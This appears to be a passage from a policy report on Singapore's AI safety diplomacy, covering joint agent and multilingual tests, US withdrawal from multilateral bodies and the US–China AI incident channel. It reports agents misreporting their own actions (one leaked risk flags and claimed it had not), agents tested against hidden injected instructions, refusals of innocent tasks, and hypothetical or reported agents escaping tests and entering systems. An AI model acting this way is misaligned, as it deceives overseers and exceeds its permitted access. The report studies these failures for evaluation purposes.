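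Automated judges have trouble with politeness conventions as well as meaning. In Farsi a blunt refusal can seem rude, so the models often gave their reasons before refusing. The judge tended to miss these refusals because it detected refusals only at the start of an answer. It also gave different verdicts on two versions of a story about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. It accepted the English version, in which the hero had a Western name, but rejected the Farsi version, in which he had an Afghan name, for endorsing illegal weapons.

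### Agents in nine languages

The network's third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions from a third party, or the request was so vague that a careless agent might send information to the wrong person.

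The agent with the larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23 per cent. Both scores were much lower than in the chat exercise, although the models and tasks were different. Many of the failures were not dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks failed in ways like these.

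The gap between languages was less clear than in the chat tests. The larger model did best in English, but the smaller one did not. A difference of 2 percentage points is only about three tasks, and the teams ran each task once. Some failures occurred because a name was translated in the task but not in the software tool the agent needed.

One automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans.

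### Twelve routine tasks in Singapore and South Korea

Singapore and South Korea then studied data leaks that happen without an attacker. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, arranging a meeting or booking a flight. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each model, for a total of 720 runs. A judge model checked each run against criteria for doing the job correctly and handling data safely.

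Between 15.0 and 58.3 per cent of runs met every criterion, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the environment. The models met individual criteria much more often, including 80 to 100 per cent of those on safety. The rate for whole runs is lower because missing one criterion fails a run. If a task has ten criteria and an agent meets each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it has about a 35 per cent chance of meeting all ten (0.9¹⁰).

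In one task, a customer asked about a late laptop and pressed the agent for the supplier's details and prices, which the company keeps confidential. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models did the job correctly all ten times but mishandled data each time. The third handled the data safely every time but missed about 3 per cent of the criteria for doing the job, so a company that checked only customer service would have ranked it last.

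Agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. In a refund task, one agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags but listed them in its message anyway. It then reported that it had not revealed them, so a supervisor who read only the report would have missed the leak.

Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was for the two institutes to reproduce each other's scores. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model was fully correct in 58.3 per cent of Singapore's runs and 35.0 per cent of South Korea's. Safety scores were more stable. Across the three models and both sets of tasks, the share of fully safe runs never differed by more than 8 percentage points between the institutes. This agreement makes the safety results more convincing than either institute's would be alone.

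The two environments still shared some weaknesses. The same model judged the runs and played the user, and when playing the user it sometimes invented facts. People checked only a tenth of the runs. In an earlier round with different models, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), human reviewers disagreed with 18 per cent of the judge's safety marks. In the Korean half of that round, the weakest agent failed so early that it had few chances to leak anything, and 82 per cent of the safety checks never applied.

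### A niche for Asian middle powers?

Multilingual testing needs native speakers more than computing power, so it suits countries that cannot build a frontier model. Singapore has four official languages, but it needed partners to provide speakers of Korean, Khmer and Thai. Those partners have also contributed in other ways.

Japan has been the most important partner for multilingual data. Its team translated AnswerCarefully, a Japanese set of safety questions, for the network's exercise and ran its own tests in Japanese. Several Japanese institutions, including the national AI safety institute, had already sent people to the first challenge, according to the University of Tokyo (2024).

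South Korea has done more of the engineering. Besides building the second environment for the 12 tasks, its institute tested how a model's size and settings affected its safety as an agent. Larger models were usually safer, but changing the randomness of their answers made no significant difference. In the chat exercise, the Korean team found 98 cases in which an attack worked only in Korean and 29 in which it worked only in English.

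India has more languages to test than either country but has been less involved. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras sent teams to both challenges, and IMDA reported in 2025 that IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, was looking to run a similar exercise in languages beyond Hindi. But no Indian institute took part in the network's second or third exercise, even though both covered Telugu and the third also covered Hindi.

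Institutes outside Asia also contribute to multilingual testing. Canada's supplied the Cantonese and Farsi annotators, and Kenya's covered Kiswahili. A large developer could also hire speakers of all these languages, but it would find it harder to get several governments to agree on how to mark an answer. A coordinator like Singapore is most useful for reaching that agreement. Demand for this work could shrink if new models close the gap between English and other languages, although someone would still have to decide what counts as offensive in Jakarta or Seoul.

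### Did any developer change a model?

The first challenge was meant to influence developers. Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* described the challenge's report as a way to point out developers' blind spots. Vij and colleagues likewise advised developers to train and test their models on material written in each language, not only on English benchmarks.

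None of Anthropic, Meta, Google, Mistral or Cohere is publicly known to have changed a model because of these tests, though developers may have used the findings privately. A change would be hard to trace because the network did not report which model got which score. Anonymity probably makes developers and institutes more willing to cooperate, but it also removes the public pressure on a company whose model did badly.

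The teams finished the multilingual tests by February 2025 and released a short account that month, but the full report didn't come out until January 2026, after Google had replaced Gemma 2. A developer that wanted to train on examples from the tests would have needed them much earlier.

The realists have therefore still not seen what they asked for, a case in which a frontier developer changed course. The institutes have learned a good deal about testing from the tests, including that they should not trust an automated judge in a language nobody on the team can read.

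### Chinese testers but no known Chinese models

Chinese institutes took part in both of Singapore's red teaming challenges, but they do not appear among the participants in the safety institutes' joint tests.

| Exercise | Chinese institute | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural bias challenge, 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | No |
| Network pilot, 2024 | None known | Not known |
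| Network multilingual test | None | No |
| Network agent test | None | Not disclosed |
| Singapore–Korea agent test | None | Not disclosed |
| Data-leakage challenge, 2026 | Concordia AI | No |

The challenges brought the two sides into some contact. In 2024 the Chinese team used an American non-profit's testing platform and tested three of the four models, which must have included Claude, Llama or both. In 2026 Concordia AI's five testers attacked applications that ran on Google's Gemma or a model derived from it. Cultural bias and simulated leaks are fairly safe subjects for rivals to work on together.

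Chinese experts examined American models, but no American team took part and nobody examined a Chinese model. IMDA could have included one of China's open-weight models without asking permission. By the time of the second challenge, AI Singapore had built a version of SEA-LION on Alibaba's Qwen, but the organisers used the version built on Gemma.

In the network's exercises, institutes from outside mainland China decided which Mandarin answers were acceptable. A reader in Beijing might have judged some of them differently, especially on political subjects. The American institute helped lead the pilot, but no American body took part in the two later exercises. Singapore has shown in these tests that it can coordinate difficult technical work, mostly with American allies, but not yet that it can do so between the American and Chinese sides.

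In the exercise with South Korea, each institute kept its own test environment, and the two agreed on the tasks, the criteria, the models and the main features of the agents' set-up. This would be a good model for a Chinese institute and an American or British one. They could test Qwen and Gemma, which both sides can download, without giving each other access to their computers. Singapore could translate the tasks and publish the cases in which the two sides marked the same answer differently.

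## Has the work survived the American withdrawal since 2025?

The American AI safety institute helped lead the first joint test in November 2024, but it took no known part in the later ones. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and his administration has since opposed international rules for AI. It still works with other countries on measuring what AI systems can do, which is also the subject of much of Singapore's technical work.

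### What Washington refused and what it kept

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. Davies reported that the countries that refused objected to the text's lack of substance, not to AI safety. That fits Britain's complaint that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, but it fits the United States less well. In his summit speech, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vance had wanted to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity".

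In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained part of NIST. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Lutnick told CAISI to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. CAISI still tests models, but competition with China now shapes its work more openly. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

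Kratsios led a delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that included under secretaries from the state and commerce departments, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that policies focused on "safety and speculative risks" protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He also announced an American initiative on standards for AI agents, and the United States signed the summit's declaration.

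Brookings saw the signature as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The two Singapore Consensus texts are both voluntary and non-binding. But the summits' focus had shifted since 2023 from safety to spreading the use of AI, so the United States rejoined a series that had moved closer to its own position.

### The quarrel with the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The United States did not force a vote on the plan then, but it did in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*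 (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, but it has no power to regulate. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also helped plan Singapore's exchanges.

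American opposition hardened in September 2026. In his speech to the General Assembly, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

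The heads of two American companies took a different position at the same meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI's most important decisions should not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" and called for international cooperation (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree on common testing standards and on ways to verify what models can do (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, 2026).

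| Date | Forum | American position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused to sign |
| December 2025 | International Network, San Diego | Hosted the meeting |
| February 2026 | UN scientific panel | Voted against |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed |
| July 2026 | International Network, Seoul | Still a member |
| September 2026 | UN Security Council | Opposed new global governance structures |
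| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Did not sign |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Led |

Washington's return to multilateral work has therefore been selective. In 2025 the United States already preferred to work with like-minded nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The San Francisco Declaration fits that preference, since the ten signatories that Combs lists include Japan, Israel and Britain but not China. Washington also made a narrow agreement with Beijing on AI incidents in September 2026.

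The United States opposed a UN panel that only reviews evidence, but it remained in the International Network, whose members also reach international agreement on scientific questions. Its objection therefore seems to depend on who runs a body as well as what the body can impose. That should make a small technical meeting in a partner country easier for Washington to accept than a UN forum.

### The International Network after its change of name

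The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and served as its first chair. The ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All except Kenya had backed the Seoul Declaration that May.

CAISI, the American institute, hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, not to American pressure. But the American institute had dropped "safety" from its name six months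 earlier, and the British one had become the AI Security Institute in February 2025, while Singapore's institute kept the word.

The membership did not change, and the group continued to publish. In February 2026 it released a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. In July the members met in Seoul, alongside another machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide is for third-party evaluators, the firms and institutes that test other people's models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, get a model's best performance, keep useful logs and compare results.

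Test results are hard to compare when institutes use different rules. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 40 per cent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. An institute that allows one attempt per problem will report a success rate of about 40 per cent, while one that allows five and counts any success will report about 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵). Both results are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the rules might think the second institute had tested a much better model.

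Singapore's institute contributed a paper on testing whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them. It recommends realistic test environments and measures of how a system reached a result as well as the result itself. IMDA's starter kit for testing agents takes the same approach, so Singapore has a forum to promote its methods to the American government.

American methods also reach Singapore through the Network, whose guide builds on a NIST document about automated benchmarks. The two governments' testers therefore still have a working connection, even though no US federal body took part in either of Singapore's exchanges.

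The Network's purpose is narrower than it was in 2024, when its members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. Its recent publications explain how to measure a model well but not which results should delay its release. The members plan to write more guidance, especially on agents.

### Would China have a seat?

There is no public record of anyone inviting China to join the Network. The Network grew out of the Seoul Declaration, which China had not backed, and in November 2024 China had no obvious single counterpart to the American or British institute.

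In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is the body most likely to represent China, and it brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The association coordinates its members and speaks for them abroad more than it tests models, so they would have to do most of the testing if it joined the Network.

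American policy makes an invitation to China unlikely. NIST says one aim of CAISI's participation is to "counter authoritarian influence", which a Chinese delegation would reasonably take as a reference to its own government. Britain, which now coordinates the group, would take a considerable risk by proposing a member that might drive the Americans out.

Singapore has therefore brought Chinese bodies together with other countries' institutes, which the Network does not do. Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT all contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, as did the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but the American institute, CAISI, did not. CAISI can discuss testing with Singapore inside the Network, without Chinese bodies present, so it has less need to attend the exchange.

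### American attendance and money

No US federal official is on the contributor list for either Singapore exchange, and it is not publicly known whether Singapore invited any. Both exchanges took place after the Paris summit, so their guest lists cannot show how many Americans would have come before the withdrawal. The closest earlier comparison is the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared a stage with a Chinese vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui.

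The number of American contributors from frontier developers fell from 11 in 2025 to 6 in 2026, a drop of about 45 per cent that accounted for about half of the total American decline. The number from universities, non-profits and other organisations fell from about 32 to about 27, or roughly 16 per cent. The difference between these rates amounts to only a few people.

Federal policy may have discouraged some Americans from attending, but the first exchange also benefited from taking place during ICLR week. The National Science Foundation's ban on work with restricted Chinese organisations came two months after the second exchange, so it can't explain that year's attendance, though it could affect a third exchange.

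There is no sign that either exchange depended on federal money. Two organisations with strong American ties, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, supported the second exchange, but no published accounts show whether either organisation gave money, or how much.

The loss of federal support could matter more for the research that follows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that the exchange is meant to drive public and private investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with AI's capabilities. The US government is one of the world's largest funders of computer science, and nobody from its research agencies helped set the priorities.

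Singapore's own output has not slowed. At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, Josephine Teo said the government would update the Consensus and improve its testing tools over the next year, according to Digital Watch. Singapore published the new Consensus in July and a starter kit for testing agents in October.

The joint tests also grew in size and scope after the American institute stopped taking part. But the teams finished the multilingual exercise by February 2025, only weeks after Trump took office, so his policies may not be why no American body joined it.

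American absence has probably reduced the testers' access to models more than it has reduced the number of tests. Anyone could download the two models in the multilingual exercise, but CAISI and the British institute have agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that have let them examine some models before release. If CAISI joined an exercise, it could at least advise on how to arrange that kind of access, though the developers would still have to agree to extend it to other institutes.

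### Does it matter that American officials stay away?

The withdrawal may have made a host outside the United States more useful. If the US government no longer wants to convene a broad discussion of AI safety, someone else has to, and Singapore has done so twice. American scientists and companies kept attending, and the Chinese presence grew.

The companies will also sometimes support a text that their government does not. The Government of the Netherlands lists four American companies among the signatories of the Paris Declaration, which the US government did not sign.

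One participant reported that almost no Chinese people took part in the New Delhi summit, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Three months later, 22 people from Chinese institutions contributed to the Singapore Consensus. The difference may not be due only to Singapore's appeal. The New Delhi summit took place during the week of the Chinese New Year, when many people in China travel home to their families, and India's difficult relations with China may also have kept some people away.

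Sceptics can reply that the meetings are useful only as long as the companies choose to use them. The leading American developers are subject to American law. In 2026 a US order stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and no host in Singapore could have issued or lifted it. The exchange's participants also could not make a shared definition of an AI incident a condition of an American government contract. A company can also stop attending, as xAI did after the first exchange.

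The sceptics are right that Singapore can't bind the developers, but the summits that American officials attended didn't bind them either. Bletchley produced a declaration, and the companies' safety commitments in Seoul were voluntary. The limit existed before the withdrawal, and a federal delegation on Sentosa would not have removed it by itself.

The withdrawal did remove a plausible next step. American officials who helped write the Consensus could have taken parts of it back to agencies that buy AI, fund research or advise Congress. Other authorities can still act. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the European Union has its own rules. But no state government or foreign regulator can represent the United States in an agreement with China.

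On the evidence so far, the research meetings and joint tests have survived well. But Singapore had not established a way for scientific agreement to influence American policy before 2025, and it now has less chance of doing so.

### Britain's Manchester Compact and other hosts

Other governments have seen an opening. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented his country as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

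On 30 November Burnham set out what he wants from a "Manchester Compact". UK Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
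- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second guardrail resembles Prime Minister Wong's proposal for sharing incident reports, and the third resembles the outside testing in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Britain has more technical resources than Singapore to support them. Its latest budget provided another £500 million for a package that includes frontier model testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Small states that might have turned to Singapore for help with testing could accept that offer instead.

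Britain is a less obvious neutral host. It belongs to NATO, signed the San Francisco Declaration and coordinates a network that does not include China. But China sent a vice-minister to the Bletchley summit in 2023, so these ties need not prevent Chinese officials from attending meetings in Britain.

Washington may be the greater obstacle. When the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain wanted a single set of global standards, Kratsios answered that worries about control did not justify a "new global governance structure", Borenstein and Peltz reported. Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarising a Politico report on the plan, also listed China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as difficulties. The G20 normally works by consensus, so a single member can weaken or block a text. Britain could still publish the Compact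 with a smaller group of willing countries, but it would look much like the Call for Control, which neither the United States nor China signed.

France and Switzerland also compete with Burnham for ministers' and scientists' time. France convened the Security Council meeting in September and published the Paris Declaration in November. Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027, according to Brookings. Many of these events invite the same few dozen experts, and a third Singapore exchange would have to compete for their time.

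Singapore is not a G20 member and attends only when the host invites it. It has a chance to influence the Compact before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, because Britain's institute plans to publish details of new international standards by then. Singapore already works with that institute in the Network and could pass on comments about the standards from Chinese scientists in its own exchanges.

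## Do direct US–China talks make a host unnecessary?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold official talks on advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. If they can discuss these risks directly, they may have less need for a meeting in Singapore.

### From Geneva to Washington

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement. The American delegation raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's industry. No second round followed before President Biden left office. Biden and Xi Jinping made more progress in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

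Lim and Kok reported that Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. It began in trade talks instead. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the latest trade consultations had included a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

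At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, which came next, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the text. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same agreement without the term. The wording could matter if American officials come to use "super intelligence" only for the most advanced models, because older models can also cause serious incidents.

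### What the incident channel is for

Under the plan, either government could quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own country's models. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an unofficial proposal that predates the agreement, describes possible incidents such as an autonomous system malfunctioning, a non-state group stealing and spreading a frontier model's weights, or a compromised system attacking infrastructure in several countries. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* adds a military case in which an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and American commanders might want to tell the Chinese military that the craft's behaviour was unintended.

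The two governments had still not explained most of the details by early December.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Washington first spoke of threats to national security and later of "serious" incidents, without defining either |
| Who sends and receives alerts? | The two governments, but no named offices |
| How soon must an alert arrive? | Quickly, but with no deadline |
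| What must it contain? | None |
| What should the recipient do? | None |
| Must companies tell their government first? | None |

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack (reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

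An example with invented numbers shows how an alert could change Chinese officials' judgment of an incident. An American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. The officials at first see a 30 per cent chance that it was an accident and a 70 per cent chance that it was a deliberate American attack. They expect Washington to send an alert after 80 per cent of accidents, and to send a false one as cover for 20 per cent of attacks. An alert should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of an accident to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent, while the absence of one should lower it to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.56), or about 10 per cent.

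A channel that one side fails to use can therefore make a crisis worse, because the other side starts to take silence as a sign of guilt. Washington might be silent only because the company hasn't told it anything. If Washington had to attach activity logs that are hard to fake, it might manage to send a convincing false alert in only 5 per cent of attacks, and a genuine-looking alert would then raise the probability that the incident was an accident to about 87 per cent. But engineers from both countries would need to agree beforehand on which logs would convince them.

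### The record of earlier hotlines

The two countries already have a hotline between their capitals and a telephone link between their defence ministries. According to the unofficial proposal for an AI channel, the existing links have gaps in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

A lack of political will has also been a problem. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In August 2022, Beijing suspended several military contacts because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The following February, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, a refusal that better equipment would not have prevented.

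Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, is more hopeful about the new channel. He told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. In his view, the two sides only have to accept that they share some vulnerabilities; they do not need to trust each other's strategic aims first. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early on.

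Manoj Harjani, the RSIS researcher in Singapore, agreed that such a measure was easily achievable but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively. This does not really contradict Sun, who was describing a channel with clear procedures and officials willing to follow them. The history of the hotlines better supports Harjani's doubt.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

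Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent announced the main result on AI in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

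However, the evidence for a firm agreement is weak. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's general call to keep AI under human control but no agreement on military decisions. The word "major" could also exempt a strike by a single autonomous drone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

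The leaders also disagreed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before they met, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

There is no public report that the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Gilad Abiri (2026) still described it as due that month in a 24 November column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The first official dialogue, in Geneva, did not lead to a second round, so a missed date would be a bad sign. Trump and Xi have another chance to set a date in mid-December, when they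 expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

Abiri welcomed the incident channel but noted that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices would be a small step in that direction, though it would not require any developer to change its practices.

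### What China says it wants

Chinese leaders say openly that AI is risky. In Washington, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent AI's misuse and abuse, according to China's account of their talks (Stan, 2026, in *‘Always under human control’*). But Beijing rejects an American description of the danger that treats China as a large part of it.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay portraying AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, interprets the reply as a demand that China have an equal say when governments set the standards.

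A more detailed list of Chinese aims comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to state media. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes three subjects for the November round:

- a common way to classify AI risks, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major risk" or a severe loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a side that does not report
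- a wider discussion in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say

The account cites a person connected with the Chinese negotiating team, who said time had been short in September and the two sides would work on specifics in November. The list comes from the account, so it may not match China's official position exactly.

American officials could probably accept the first subject. The second would require penalties of some kind, which neither government has publicly offered. The third conflicts with American policy, since Kratsios responded to the September agreement by repeating that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. China, by contrast, favours a central role for the United Nations and has founded WAICO. The two governments can therefore agree to warn each other while disagreeing about who should write rules for everyone else.

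### What only governments can do

Official talks can achieve things that a scientific meeting cannot, because governments can restrain their own armed forces, change export rules and require companies to report accidents. Governments can also share intelligence over a secure line within hours, while an annual research exchange is no use during a crisis.

Direct talks can also give other people permission to talk. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, stressed the value of a "green light from the top" in China (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). A Chinese company worried about meeting American rivals has less to fear if Xi has endorsed the subject. Direct talks could therefore help Singapore attract participants.

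Direct talks could also take over some of Singapore's work. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at the same event that the two sides hold technical exchanges on loss of control, on models that detect when someone is testing them, and on building test environments that a model can't escape. The 2026 Singapore Consensus already includes the first two. If CAISI began discussing them regularly with a Chinese institute, officials in both countries would have less reason to wait for a report from Sentosa.

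Such exchanges would probably start small. Chan recommended "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, said arms control was the wrong model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Singapore's exchanges and joint tests mostly produce the same things, so a modest official agenda overlaps with Singapore's work more than an ambitious one would.

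### What the direct talks lack

The officials who began the dialogue in September deal mainly with finance and trade. They can bring in technical experts, but it is hard for members of a government delegation to admit that their own country's tests don't work. The Singapore Consensus, whose contributors take part as individuals, has acknowledged weaknesses in both sides' tests.

Companies are also missing from the new channel, as Lim and Kok noted. In the port example, the company holds the logs and is the first to know that its agent has escaped. Neither government has announced that developers must share information with the channel. American frontier developers and Alibaba have sent people to Singapore, but they did not commit to sharing such information there either.

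A direct channel between the US and China also leaves out other countries. An alert from Washington to Beijing would not have warned Australia when an OpenAI agent entered its health-statistics portal. Prime Minister Wong's proposed pilot for sharing incident reports is meant for such countries, but it has not started.

Another weakness is that the AI dialogue grew out of the trade consultations and could collapse if they did. The two governments' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington to test the improvement in relations.

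Unofficial contacts have sometimes outlasted official ones. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has continued since 2019, even though Beijing suspended military contacts in 2022. Because the dialogue had no government host, its survival is evidence for unofficial talks in general but not for Singapore's role in them. A serious breakdown in US–China relations would also affect talks in Singapore, because either government can discourage or prevent its scientists from travelling.

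### Did unofficial meetings shape the official agenda?

There is no known evidence that the Singapore exchanges did. The Chinese announcements in September and Bessent's reported remarks in November mention neither Singapore nor any unofficial dialogue.

The subjects do overlap. The 2025 Singapore Consensus recommended sharing records of serious incidents and warnings about dangerous systems more than a year before Trump and Xi agreed on their channel. But officials could easily have thought of an AI hotline without reading the Consensus, since crisis hotlines have existed since the Cold War and AI agents had broken into real computer systems in the months before the summit.

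The unofficial US–China dialogues have somewhat closer links to the official talks. Sun works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, and Yuyuan Tantian interviewed leading participants in track 2 talks before publishing its list. The first subject on that list, common definitions of risk, resembles the Brookings and Tsinghua teams' work on their glossaries. Outside experts had also proposed an incident channel before the governments did. Officials could therefore have drawn on these ideas, but no public evidence shows that they did. A negotiator naming a source would settle the question, as would an official definition copied from one of the glossaries or the Consensus.

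### How the work could be divided

The incident channel is a practical way to combine the two kinds of talks. The governments would run the channel, because only they can speak for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Scientists and engineers could meet elsewhere to draft a severity scale and a format for alerts.

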